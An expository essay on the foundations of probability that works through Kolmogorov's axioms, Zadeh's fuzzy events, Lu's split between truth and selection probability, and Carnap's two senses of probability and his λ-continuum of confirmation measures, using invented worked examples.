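# Logical and statistical probability: Carnap's two senses and Zadeh's probability of fuzzy events

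## Does a probability belong to an element, a set or a sentence?

Probability theory uses a number from 0 to 1 to express how likely something is, but it does not settle what the number measures, and philosophers have given several answers. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap held that the word "probability" has two meanings, one concerning how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and the other concerning how often a kind of event occurs. The electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh later extended the idea of an event to classes with blurred edges, such as elderly people. More recently, Chenguang Lu, who works on information theory, has argued that the same hypothesis has two probabilities, one of being true and one of being selected.

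These proposals share some basic mathematics that assigns probabilities to sets. In ordinary speech, people more often assign them to single things ("the probability of a six") or to statements ("it will probably rain"), and it is easy to switch between these usages without noticing.

### Outcomes and events

The standard theory comes from the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950) first appeared in German in 1933. It starts from the set E of all possible outcomes of an experiment. An event is a set of outcomes that has a probability, and it occurs when the actual outcome belongs to the set. In Kolmogorov's example, a coin is tossed twice and the possible outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT. The event "the same face comes up twice" is the set {HH, TT}.

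The events have to form a field, which means that E is an event and that the union, intersection and difference of any two events are events as well. A function P then gives each event A a number P(A), subject to three conditions:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
- P(E) = 1;
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no outcome in common.

The set E, its field of events and the function P together form a probability space. Kolmogorov adds one further axiom for infinite sets, and probability spaces with this axiom are still the dominant model in pure and applied work, according to Cosyns (2026), *On the Foundations of Logic and Probability, II Modal Probability Spaces*.

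In an invented population, 30% of people are aged 0–17, 30% are 18–39, 25% are 40–64, and 15% are 65 or over. The experiment is to draw one person at random and note their age band. There are four outcomes and 2⁴ = 16 events, from the empty set to E, the set of all four outcomes. In a finite case, Kolmogorov assigns each outcome a non-negative number, with the numbers adding up to 1, and defines the probability of a set as the sum of its members' numbers. For instance, the probability that the person drawn is under 40 is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

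Since P is a function on sets, the expression P(x), with x a single outcome, strictly has no meaning. People use it to mean P({x}), the probability of the set whose only member is x. For example, the probability 0.25 belongs to the event {40–64}, whose only member, 40–64, is one possible outcome of the draw. Kolmogorov calls the element itself an "elementary event", whereas Frič and Papčo (2014), in *Fuzzified Probability*, use that name for the one-member set, but the arithmetic is the same. Any distinction between probabilities that belong to elements and probabilities that belong to sets should therefore take into account that, in Kolmogorov's theory, the probability of an element is already the probability of a set.

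Much the same is true of random variables. A random variable is a function that gives each outcome a number, provided that for every number a, the outcomes with values below a are an event. Frič and Papčo remark that it is neither random nor a variable. The function is fixed, and only the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a museum admits children free, charges visitors between 18 and 64 10 euros, and charges those 65 and over 5 euros. The ticket price X is a random variable on the four bands. "X = 10" is shorthand for the set {18–39, 40–64}, although it looks like a statement about a single number. The probability of this set is 0.55.

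### Single points on a continuous scale

When ages are exact rather than grouped into bands, the probability of a single element is no longer useful. Kolmogorov instead uses the distribution function F(a), the probability that the value lies below a. The probability of the interval from a up to b is then F(b) − F(a). If F has a derivative f, then f is the probability density, and the probability of an interval is the area under f over that interval.

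Suppose the people in the 18–39 band are spread evenly over the 22 years between their eighteenth and fortieth birthdays. The density there is 0.30/22, or about 0.0136 per year. A one-year interval within the band has probability 0.0136, and a one-day interval about 0.000037. An exact age, given to infinitely many decimal places, lies inside intervals as short as one likes, so its probability is smaller than every positive number and must be 0. The band as a whole still has probability 0.30.

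An interval can have probability 0.30 even though each point in it has probability 0, because the addition rule does not cover all the points of an interval. The third condition above applies to two sets at a time and so, by repetition, to any finite number of them. Kolmogorov's additional axiom, the axiom of continuity, extends the rule to an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. An interval contains more points than any such sequence can list, so the axioms give no rule for adding up their probabilities. Kolmogorov regarded infinite probability spaces as only idealized models of real processes, and wrote that he restricted himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the additional axiom.

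So an event with probability 0 is not necessarily impossible. Everyone has some exact age, so each draw produces an event that had probability 0. Kolmogorov went further and warned that such an event might even occur in a long enough series of trials, say once in n. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, shows that this stronger claim is consistent with the axioms for finite spaces but conflicts with the axiom of continuity. Under that axiom, if someone names an event of probability 0 in advance, the probability that it ever occurs is 0, even in an endless series of trials.

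Whether something is an element or a set depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. The age band 18–39 is a single outcome in the space of four bands, but an interval, and so a set of outcomes, in the space of exact ages. Its probability is 0.30 in both spaces.

### Predicates and sentences

"x is an adult" is a predicate: it has a place to fill and is neither true nor false until something fills it. If "adult" means a person of 18 or over, the predicate is true of the last three bands, and so it picks out the set {18–39, 40–64, 65+}. "The probability that x is an adult" is the probability of that set, 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70. The letter x stands for whoever the draw happens to produce. Operations on sets, events and predicates run in parallel:

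| Sets | Events | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Union of A and B | At least one of them occurs | x is A or x is B |
| Intersection of A and B | Both occur | x is A and x is B |
| Complement of A | A does not occur | x is not A |
| B is a subset of A | If B occurs, A occurs | Whatever is B is A |

"Ann is an adult", by contrast, is a proposition, which is either true or false. If Ann is 34, it is true, and the figure of 0.70 has no obvious bearing on it. Someone who knows only that Ann was drawn at random from this population might well give the sentence a probability of 0.70. But this infers something about one person from the make-up of a population, and the inference depends on what the speaker knows about Ann.

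There is a long tradition of assigning probabilities to propositions. Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, quote the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, who proposed replacing events with the propositions that assert them, so that a probability concerns the truth of a proposition. The axioms carry over with little change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version in which no sentence has a negative probability, every logical truth has probability 1, and, when A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms imply that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes.

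For most purposes the choice between sets and sentences is therefore a matter of convenience, but it matters when two predicates happen to be true of the same things. If every adult in our population has a tax number and no child does, then "x is an adult" and "x has a tax number" pick out the same set, and both have probability 0.70 in the population. Yet they differ in meaning, and neither logically implies the other. A theory that derives probabilities from meanings can give them different values, which is impossible in a theory that assigns probabilities only to sets. Cosyns lists among the standing complaints against the usual framework that representing every event as a set impoverishes the formalism.

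Neither version of the axioms fixes what P measures, so both leave open Carnap's question about what "probability" means. Kolmogorov had frequencies in mind. He wrote that if one repeats an experiment n times and event A occurs m times, one can be practically certain that m/n will be close to P(A) when n is large. The axioms are natural for frequencies, since m/n is never negative, equals 1 for the event that contains every outcome, and adds up for events that cannot occur together. But many other quantities also satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions mass and length, once they are scaled so that the total is 1. Each age band's share of the population's combined body weight satisfies the axioms too, but nobody would call it a probability.

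### Averages and blurred edges

The average of a random variable, or its expectation, is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the probability of that value. For the museum ticket this comes to 0 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.15 = 6.25 euros.

Any probability can be written as an average of this kind. The characteristic function of a set gives the value 1 to its members and 0 to everything else. For "adult" the values over the four bands are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their average is

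0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.70,

which is the probability of the set again. Kolmogorov applies the identity to a region of the plane whose shape depends on chance: the probability that a given point falls inside the region is the average, at that point, of the region's characteristic function. There the point stays put and the set varies, the reverse of drawing a person and asking whether a fixed word applies.

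Averages are especially useful when a class has no sharp boundary. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but it is unclear whether bacteria are. To handle such cases, Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, let the characteristic function take any value from 0 to 1. This is a membership function, and the class it defines is a fuzzy set. His example is the class of real numbers much greater than 1, where the degree of membership is 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He calls such an assignment precise, "albeit subjective". An ordinary, or crisp, set is the special case in which only 0 and 1 occur.

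"Elderly" is a word of this sort. Suppose its degrees over the four bands are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.9, where the numbers are again invented and everyone within a band has the same degree. Zadeh defines operations on fuzzy sets element by element. The complement has degree 1 minus the original degree, the union takes the larger of two degrees, and the intersection takes the smaller.

| Age band | Share | Adult | Elderly | Not elderly | Elderly or not elderly | Elderly and not elderly |
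|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 18–39 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40–64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 65+ | 0.15 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When every degree is 0 or 1, these rules reduce to the ordinary set operations. Another of Zadeh's reasons for taking the maximum is that it gives the smallest fuzzy set containing both originals. One fuzzy set contains another if its degree is at least as high for every element, as "adult" contains "elderly". Several familiar laws still hold, including De Morgan's law that "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A and not B". The law that everything is either A or not A fails, since "elderly or not elderly" has degree only 0.8 for people aged 40 to 64, where the law requires 1.

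Zadeh insisted that a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical in nature". The degrees for "elderly" add up to 1.1. They need not add up to 1, because they do not divide a population among the bands. The degree of "A and B" at a given element depends only on the degrees of A and of B there, but the probabilities of A and of B do not determine the probability of "A and B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point about probabilities to the logicians Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams, who used it to deny that probabilities are a kind of truth value. In our population, the events {0–17} and {18–39} each have probability 0.30, and the probability that both occur is 0. If both events are {0–17}, each still has probability 0.30, but the probability that both occur is 0.30.

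Membership degrees are better candidates for truth values, and Zadeh notes that on this reading they belong to a logic with a continuum of truth values. The membership function of the set of elderly people is then also the truth function of the predicate "x is elderly", which gives the degree to which the predicate is true of each x. It does not give a probability for "elderly", which is not one of the 16 events and so has no value under Kolmogorov's P. Zadeh needed a further definition, published in 1968, to assign it one.

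### Being true and being said

The probability that "adult" is true of the person drawn is 0.70. Suppose a speaker then describes each person drawn in one word. The speaker might call an adult "adult", but might instead say "student", "nurse" or "pensioner". An outcome now consists of a person and a word, and two events involve "adult", one in which the word is true of the person and one in which the speaker chooses it. The probability of the first is the word's truth probability, T, and the probability of the second is its selection probability, P(y). Lu calls these "logical" and "statistical" probability. In Lu's *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), a statistical probability is distinguished by an equals sign in its definition, as in P(Y = y), where Y is the label or hypothesis that comes up.

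No axiom requires the logical and statistical probabilities to agree, and they can differ greatly. Lu's *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) gives tautologies as the extreme case, with a logical probability of 1 and a statistical probability close to 0. For example, "adult or not an adult" is true of everybody, but hardly anyone would say it. So far, though, being true and being said are two different events, and Kolmogorov's theory allows any number of events. Can "adult" itself have both probabilities, and would they be two senses of "probability" or one sense applied twice?

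## Which two senses of probability did Carnap distinguish?

Carnap claimed that the word "probability" has two meanings. This is more than a difference in value. The share of adults in a population differs from the share of people over 65, but both are the same kind of probability. He set out the claim in a 1945 paper, "The Two Concepts of Probability", and at length in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, gave a plain version with little formal apparatus.

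Carnap's probability1 is the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h. His probability2 is the long-run relative frequency of one property among the things that have another. Carnap (1947), in *Probability as a Guide in Life*, took an example of each from science. A physicist who gives the value 0.03 to the probability that a molecule in a body of hydrogen has an energy within a certain interval is using probability2, and means that 3% of the molecules do. A scientist who calls one hypothesis more probable than another, given certain observations, is using probability1, and means that the observations support it more strongly.

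### What theories of probability try to explain

Carnap arrived at the distinction by asking what the existing theories of probability were about. He regarded each as an attempt at explication, his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. For example, "warm" gave way to "warmer than" and then to temperature in degrees. The replacement may depart from ordinary use where that helps, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish.

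According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, Carnap wanted an explicatum to be exact, similar enough to the old concept, useful in further theorizing and, other things being equal, simple. These are all matters of degree, so an explicatum can be better or worse for a purpose, but none is uniquely correct. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that this procedure changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise because ordinary language is imprecise, and may disappear when someone states them exactly.

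The two senses of "probability" are explicanda, meanings that people already gave the word before anyone proposed a replacement. The proposed replacements, or explicata, are far more numerous. The mathematician Richard von Mises replaced the everyday notion of frequency with the limit that a frequency approaches in an infinite random sequence, and Carnap offered numerical measures of his own for probability1. One can reject von Mises's limits as a bad explicatum and still accept that frequencies are worth explaining.

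The word "confirm" was also ambiguous, since it can refer to how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence or to how much the evidence raises its probability. Suppose a medical test raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.001 to 0.05. The result confirms the disease in the sense of adding support, but the disease is still improbable. Carnap separated the two meanings in the 1962 preface to the book's second edition and admitted that parts of the first edition had confused them. Probability1 is the probability given the evidence, 0.05 here, not the size of the increase.

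### Two schools with different subjects

In 1945 Carnap noted that writers on probability had introduced their subject with phrases as different as "degree of belief", "degree of reasonable expectation" and "relative frequency". Most of them assumed they were all working on one problem, and therefore that a frequency theory and a logical theory could not both be right. Carnap thought the phrases expressed only two concepts, apart from slight variations, and that much of the dispute was therefore futile.

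Carnap gave an example from each side of a theorist who failed to recognize the other concept. Von Mises, who had built the first complete frequency theory, held that it was meaningless to speak of the probability that a particular individual will die, and that everyday uses of the word outside statistics had nothing to do with the mathematical theory. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whose theory of probability1 Carnap considered the most advanced, rejected frequency definitions because nobody knows the results of observations at the outset, so a theory built on them would have no starting point. Jeffreys also maintained that practising statisticians all rely on degrees of reasonable belief without noticing it. Each man judged the other concept by a requirement that suited only his own.

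In the 1955 essay, Carnap argues that probability1 was the older concept. The first major treatise on probability, published by Jacob Bernoulli in 1713, was called *Ars Conjectandi*, the art of conjecture, and Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted the theory to guide our judgements. Those who proposed frequency theories in the 1920s believed that they were making Laplace's concept exact. Carnap's main evidence against them is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The principle is absurd as a claim about frequencies, because ignorance about a die does not make its faces come up equally often, but it has some merit as a rule about what it is reasonable to expect. Carnap found it more plausible that Laplace meant it as a rule of this kind than that one of the greatest minds of the century chose an obvious absurdity as a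 basic principle.

This is an argument from charity, and it would be weak if Laplace and his followers had moved between the two senses without noticing. Carnap suspected that they sometimes did, and he thought they had slipped into probability2 when they wrote of "unknown probabilities".

Carnap was not the first to distinguish two concepts of probability. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had remarked in 1926 that statisticians mostly accepted the frequency theory while logicians mostly rejected it, so the two groups were probably using the word in different senses. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), had complained that defining probability as statistical frequency excludes many judgements that people generally take to be about probability. But Carnap thought Keynes and Jeffreys "went too far" in concluding that science could do without the frequency concept.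 In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequency theorist, had already called the view that the two concepts are entirely different the "disparity conception", and attributed it to a great many authors. He rejected it, holding that the two concepts are really one.

### Sentences and properties

Probability2 relates two properties. "The probability that a member of this population is an adult is 0.70" relates the property of being an adult to the property of belonging to the population, without referring to any particular person. If the second property is instead being 65 or over, the frequency of adults is 1.

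Probability1 is a relation between a hypothesis, such as "Ann is an adult", and a sentence stating the evidence, such as that Ann was drawn at random from a population in which 70% are adults. If we add to the evidence that Ann has a driving licence, the probability1 rises, although the population is the same. Probability1 applies to propositions, while probability2 applies to predicates. Speakers often leave out the evidence, and Carnap then takes them to mean all the relevant information they have.

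His example of a probability that cannot be a frequency is a juror's belief that the defendant is very probably innocent. The trial evidence may fit nobody else, and if it did fit several people, the juror would not know what fraction of them were innocent. A frequency theorist could answer that the juror is relying on some rough class of similar cases. But the juror's belief makes sense even though the juror has not counted such a class and may not have one in mind.

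The example of the die shows the same difference. Three people are about to see a throw. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube, so for this observer each face has a probability1 of 1/6. The second also knows that the die is heavily loaded, but not which face the load favours, so each face still has a probability1 of 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace, so the probability1 of an ace is above 1/6. The die's physical properties don't depend on who observes it, so its probability2 of landing ace is the same for all three, whether or not any of them knows its value.

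A statement of probability2 can be true of a die that no one ever throws. When a physicist examines a perfect cube and gives the ace a probability of 1/6, the number refers to the frequency that a long enough series of throws would produce. Carnap points out that the statement would still hold if someone destroyed the die before the first throw. He compares the statement to calling an object elastic, which also describes the object's present state by how it would react to a test.

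### True by logic or true of the world

Carnap calls a sentence L-true if logic and the meanings of its words are enough to make it true, as with "Every adult is an adult". The truth of a factual sentence, such as "70% of the population are adults", depends on how things are. Every statement of probability2 is factual, while every true statement of probability1 is L-true.

This is hard to accept at first, because probability1 statements are often about the weather or the outcome of an election. In 1945 Carnap considered the statement that the probability of rain tomorrow, given certain meteorological observations, is 1/5. Critics asked how anyone could verify it, since tomorrow we will see either rain or no rain, and nothing we see will correspond to 1/5. Carnap answered that the statement gives the strength of a logical relation between the prediction and the observations, not a property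 of tomorrow's rain, so it doesn't need to be checked against the weather.

Carnap compared probability1 with deduction. "It will rain tomorrow" follows from "it will rain and be windy tomorrow", and we can know this without waiting to see tomorrow's weather. The premise of a deduction completely guarantees its conclusion, whereas a weather report only partly guarantees the prediction of rain. Probability1 measures the degree of that partial guarantee.

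The comparison is limited because logicians largely agree about what follows from what, but not about how strongly a weather report supports a prediction of rain. Someone has to define degree of confirmation before 1/5 can be right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, another supplement to the entry on Carnap, when a linguistic framework (a language together with its rules) fixes a single measure of confirmation, each numerical statement of probability1 is settled as true or false within that framework. Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language as well as to evidence, so "true by logic" here means true by the rules of a chosen framework.

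The difference also affects what it means not to know a probability. A doctor may not know how often a drug causes a headache because nobody has followed enough patients. That is an unknown probability2, and more data would help. Once the hypothesis, the evidence and the definition are fixed, a probability1 can be unknown only because nobody has worked it out. Adding data would change the evidence, and the result would be a different probability1.

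For the same reason, we can sensibly ask how probable it is, on present evidence, that the frequency of headaches lies between 5% and 10%. This is the probability1 of a statement about a probability2, and Carnap found it no odder than the probability1 of a statement about a temperature. But the probability1 of a probability1 statement, like that of "2 + 2 = 4", is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, whatever the evidence.

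### Why no frequency follows

An L-true statement is true however the world turns out, whether the die lands ace on every throw or on none. So it cannot imply that aces will come up in one sixth of the throws, or in any other proportion.

Some invented numbers for the second observer make this vivid. Suppose this person knows that the favoured face comes up in half of all throws and each of the others in one tenth, but has no idea which face is the favoured one. The probability1 of an ace on the next throw is then

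1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6.

The observer knows that the frequency of aces is either 1/2 or 1/10. Yet the probability1 of an ace is 1/6, which is certainly not the frequency.

Probability1 statements have no factual consequences, and frequency theorists argued that only a statement about the facts of nature could help anyone make a decision. Carnap answered in the 1947 paper with an analogy. An observer measures a rod three times and gets 80.0, 80.1 and 80.5. "The rod is 80.2 long" is a factual statement, and the observer does not know whether it is true. "The best estimate of the length, on these three measurements, is 80.2" follows from the definition of a best estimate, here the average. Later measurements may show that the rod has a different length, but 80.2 will still be the best estimate on the first three. People who need to use the rod act on the estimate because they have nothing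 better.

Carnap then applied this to probability, using the example of a random sample of 80 people from Chicago, 60 of whom have some property M. The hypothesis is that one more person, drawn at random from the rest of the city, will also have M. Carnap assumed for illustration that its degree of confirmation is 0.73, close to the observed 3/4. He could prove, for a large class of confirmation measures, that this number is also the best estimate of the frequency of M in the whole city, meaning the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their degrees of confirmation. An observer with this evidence should be willing to bet on the hypothesis at odds of up to 73 to 27. If a census later finds a quite different frequency, the estimate is still correct as an estimate based on the sample.

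The argument works because the observer uses the logical probability1 statement together with the evidence about the 80 people. The evidence supplies the facts, and the statement connects them to a number. The loaded die fits this account too. The observer's 1/6 is a weighted average of 1/2 and 1/10, so it need not equal either value.

Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, draws the stronger conclusion that Carnap reduced probability2 to probability1 and really believed in one concept. Kaneko infers this from Carnap's view that when we say a batter with an average of 0.3 has a probability of 0.3 of making a hit this time, we have in mind an estimate of a frequency, which is a kind of probability1. Kaneko's reading seems right about many everyday remarks that look statistical. But there must be a real frequency to estimate, and the Chicago theorem would have no content without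 a real frequency of M in the city. In 1955 Carnap still held that science needs both concepts, with statistical probability in its laws and inductive probability in judgements about how well the evidence supports them.

### Probability and truth

Reichenbach had proposed replacing the two values true and false with a continuous scale of probability. Carnap opposed this in 1945. If the evidence confirms a hypothesis to degree 2/3, the hypothesis is still either true or false, and 2/3 is not a third possibility between them.

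A hypothesis's probability1, or degree of confirmation, depends on the evidence it is compared with, but its truth value does not. Suppose that 20 of 30 patients have recovered after taking a drug, and that on this evidence the hypothesis "the next patient will recover" has a probability1 of 2/3. If the next patient does not recover, the hypothesis was false, but the evidence still supported it to degree 2/3. Adding to the evidence that this patient was unusually frail would have lowered the degree of confirmation without changing whether the patient would recover.

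Carnap's argument depends on the hypothesis having a sharp meaning, so it does not cover the earlier invented example of a 50-year-old to whom "elderly" applies to degree 0.2. More evidence can settle whether a patient recovers, but someone who knows everything about the 50-year-old may still say 0.2. A degree of truth like this, if such a thing exists, is therefore not a degree of confirmation.

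### Is degree of belief a third sense?

The most persistent objection to Carnap's pair is that it leaves out a person's actual degree of belief. Ann's brother may be 90% sure that it will rain, which is a fact about him rather than a frequency or a relation between sentences. Carnap answered in 1945 that writers who defined probability as "degree of belief" usually meant the degree that is reasonable on given evidence, which is probability1 described in psychological terms. In the 1955 definition, too, saying that h has probability p on evidence e means that someone who had e, and no other relevant knowledge, would be unreasonable to bet on h at odds higher than p to 1 − p.

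Ramsey had already attacked the idea of such an objective standard. In a passage quoted in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, he wrote of Keynes's logical relations, "I do not perceive them". He suspected that others did not perceive them either, since they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. This is a serious problem for Keynes, who thought people could at least sometimes perceive the relations directly. The objection has less force against Carnap, who proposed to define degrees of confirmation and so did not need anyone to perceive them. But people then disagree about which definition to adopt.

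Later subjectivists, among them Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, used "probability" for a person's own degrees of belief, subject to the laws of probability. By 1971 Carnap had accommodated this use by distinguishing credence from credibility. Credence is how strongly a person believes something at a given time. Credibility is a function that assigns values before there is any evidence about particular individuals. Combining it with a person's total evidence gives the credence that would be rational for that person. Carnap required credibility to treat individuals alike, so that swapping two names leaves its values unchanged. Rational credence need not have this symmetry, because someone who knows that one patient smokes and another does not should expect different things of them. Since de Finetti and Savage were writing about credence, Carnap wrote that they were "quite right" to restrict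 the symmetry requirement to special cases.

The philosopher David Lewis (1980) thought Carnap was right to distinguish two concepts of probability but had not picked quite the right ones. Lewis preferred credence to degree of confirmation, and objective chance to long-run frequency. The change to credence is the larger one, because credences vary from person to person even when the evidence is the same. The change to objective chance is smaller, because Carnap had already described the probability of an ace as a physical disposition of the die.

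Scholars dispute how far Carnap himself moved in that direction. *What Is Probability, Or: Rudolf Carnap, Logical Bayesian?* places most of the change in his description of the explicandum, and much less in the formal theory. Carnap never seems to have given up symmetry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but over the years he accepted more and more confirmation measures as adequate. Two reasonable people with the same evidence can therefore choose different measures and arrive at different values for the same hypothesis. Each value is true by logic relative to its measure, but the meanings of the hypothesis and the evidence do not determine which measure to use.

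## How can a logical probability be computed from meanings alone?

In his 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap outlined a way to measure confirmation. The first step is to list all the situations that a simple language can describe and divide a total weight of 1 among them. The degree to which any sentence of the language supports any other can then be calculated from these weights. Carnap also proposed one particular division of the weight.

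### Three patients and one predicate

Suppose a language has the names a, b and c for three patients who take a drug, and one predicate F, "x recovers". A state description is a sentence that specifies whether F is true of each patient, such as "a and b recover and c does not". Each patient either recovers or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions.

The range of a sentence is the set of state descriptions in which it is true. "a recovers" is true in four of the eight, and "a and b recover" in two. We can find a sentence's range from its meaning alone, without knowing what happened to the patients. A sentence is L-true if its range contains all eight state descriptions. One sentence logically implies another if its range lies inside the other's.

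The basic predicates must be logically independent. If "adult" and "child" were both basic, Ann would be both in some state descriptions, which the meanings of the words rule out.

A measure m gives each state description a positive number, and the numbers add up to 1. For any other sentence, m is the sum of the numbers in its range, and for a contradiction it is 0. The degree of confirmation of a hypothesis h on evidence e is then

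c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

The logical probability of h given e is the proportion of e's range, by weight, that also lies in h's range. It is 1 if e implies h and 0 if e rules h out. A value in between means that e partially implies h.

Nothing so far fixes the weights. The obvious choice is to give each of the eight state descriptions 1/8. Suppose the evidence is that a and b have recovered, and the hypothesis is that c will. Two state descriptions agree with the evidence, and c recovers in one of them, so the degree of confirmation is

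(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

The probability was also 1/2 before anyone had taken the drug, and it would be 1/2 if a and b had both failed to recover. More data would not change it either. Carnap showed that, with 101 individuals, the probability that the last one has the property is 1/2 whether 100, 50 or none of the others have it. Giving equal weights amounts to treating the patients as separate tosses of a fair coin, where one result has no bearing on the next. Yet Carnap found this method in the work of Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and even in one chapter of Keynes's book.

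Carnap's own proposal, m*, first divides the weight equally among structure descriptions, which specify how many patients recover but not which ones. With three patients there are four structure descriptions, for three, two, one or no recoveries, so each receives 1/4. m* then divides each 1/4 equally among the state descriptions that fit that structure description.

| Number who recover | State descriptions | Equal weights: each state | m*: each state |
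|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

On the evidence that a and b have recovered, the degree of confirmation that c will recover is now

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

The function that m* yields in this way is called c*. Its value for a further recovery is 1/2 with no evidence, 2/3 after one recovery and 3/4 after two. If a recovers and b does not, the value returns to 1/2. Past recoveries raise the probability of another because m* gives uniform states more weight from the start. Once a and b have recovered, the state in which c also recovers has three times the weight of the state in which c does not. Philosophers had often tried to justify induction by assuming that nature is uniform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap saw m* as replacing this claim about the world with a requirement on the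 measure.

With a single basic predicate F, c* gives Laplace's rule of succession. If s individuals have been observed and s₁ of them were F, the next one is F with probability (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2). For the earlier example, in which 20 of 30 patients recovered, this gives 21/32, or about 0.656. The value of 2/3 used earlier was just the observed frequency.

### A dial between logic and data

By 1952 Carnap had found that m* belongs to an infinite family of measures, the λ-continuum. Each member has its own value of λ (lambda), a number from 0 upwards. In the language with one predicate, the probability that the next individual is F is

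(s₁ + λ/2) / (s + λ).

One can think of λ as a number of imaginary patients, half of whom recovered, added to the records before the real patients arrive. The 1/2 is the logical part of the formula and comes from the language, in which "recovers" is one of two alternatives. The frequency s₁/s is the empirical part. The result always lies between 1/2 and s₁/s or equals one of them.

| λ | 2 of 2 recovered | 20 of 30 recovered | 20,000 of 30,000 recovered |
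|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 (same as m*) | 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 30 | 0.531 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Infinite (equal weights) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Carnap rejected both extremes of λ. If λ is 0, two recoveries out of two make a third certain, and if λ is infinite, observed recoveries don't change the probability at all. For values in between, the choice of λ matters a great deal with two patients but hardly at all with 30,000.

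Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, sets out the axioms from which Carnap later derived the general form of this rule. Under the most distinctive axiom, the λ-condition, the probability that the next individual is of a given kind depends only on how many individuals have been observed and how many were of that kind. This is natural for throws of a die, but it takes no account of resemblance between kinds. An orange flower seems better evidence than a blue one that the next flower will be red, but the two count equally under the λ-condition. Carnap knew this and meant the condition for cases where such resemblances are insignificant.

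The axioms do not determine λ. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange for one that works better. He later preferred to choose λ on more theoretical grounds, and after trying different values on a range of examples he settled on 1 or 2. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whom Psillos and Stergiou quote, objected that an adjustable parameter undermines the system's claim to be a logic. If experience decides whether a value of λ is adequate, we also need to justify the standard by which we judge that experience.

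The objection is right that meanings alone do not supply the number. Nothing in the meaning of "recovers" makes two imaginary patients a better choice than ten. But the calculation is not arbitrary once someone has chosen λ, and people who choose different finite values will still move towards agreement as they share more evidence.

### What the language contributes

If the evidence states what proportion of a population has a property, every symmetric measure gives that proportion as the probability1 that a given member has it. A measure is symmetric if swapping two names never changes the values it assigns. Suppose the evidence is that 70 of the 100 members of a population are adults, and that Ann is one of the 100. A symmetric measure gives equal weight to every way of picking out the 70 adults, and Ann is among them in 70% of the ways, so the probability1 that she is an adult is 0.70.

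Carnap thought the reasons for symmetry were compelling. The British philosopher W. E. Johnson had already required it in 1924. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Carnap had read Johnson's passage and taken notes on it but had forgotten it by the late 1940s.

Symmetry determines much less when the evidence concerns only a sample. If the number of individuals is unlimited, symmetry ensures that seeing one patient recover never makes the next recovery less probable, but it does not ensure that the next recovery becomes more probable. Carnap needed a further step to ensure that, such as giving the structure descriptions equal weight. In 1945 he admitted that he could not justify this step by the principle of indifference, because structure descriptions clearly differ in their logical features. He defended it by its consequences, which he thought agreed well with how people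 already reason from experience.

The choice of vocabulary also affects the result. Suppose we add a second predicate, "x is left-handed", to the language of the three patients. There are now four kinds of patient, and "recovers" covers two of them. Carnap called the number of kinds that a predicate covers its width. If there are k kinds and F has width w, the rule for c* becomes

(s₁ + w) / (s + k).

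After two recoveries, the probability of a third is (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3, compared with 3/4 in the smaller language. Neither the evidence nor the hypothesis mentions handedness.

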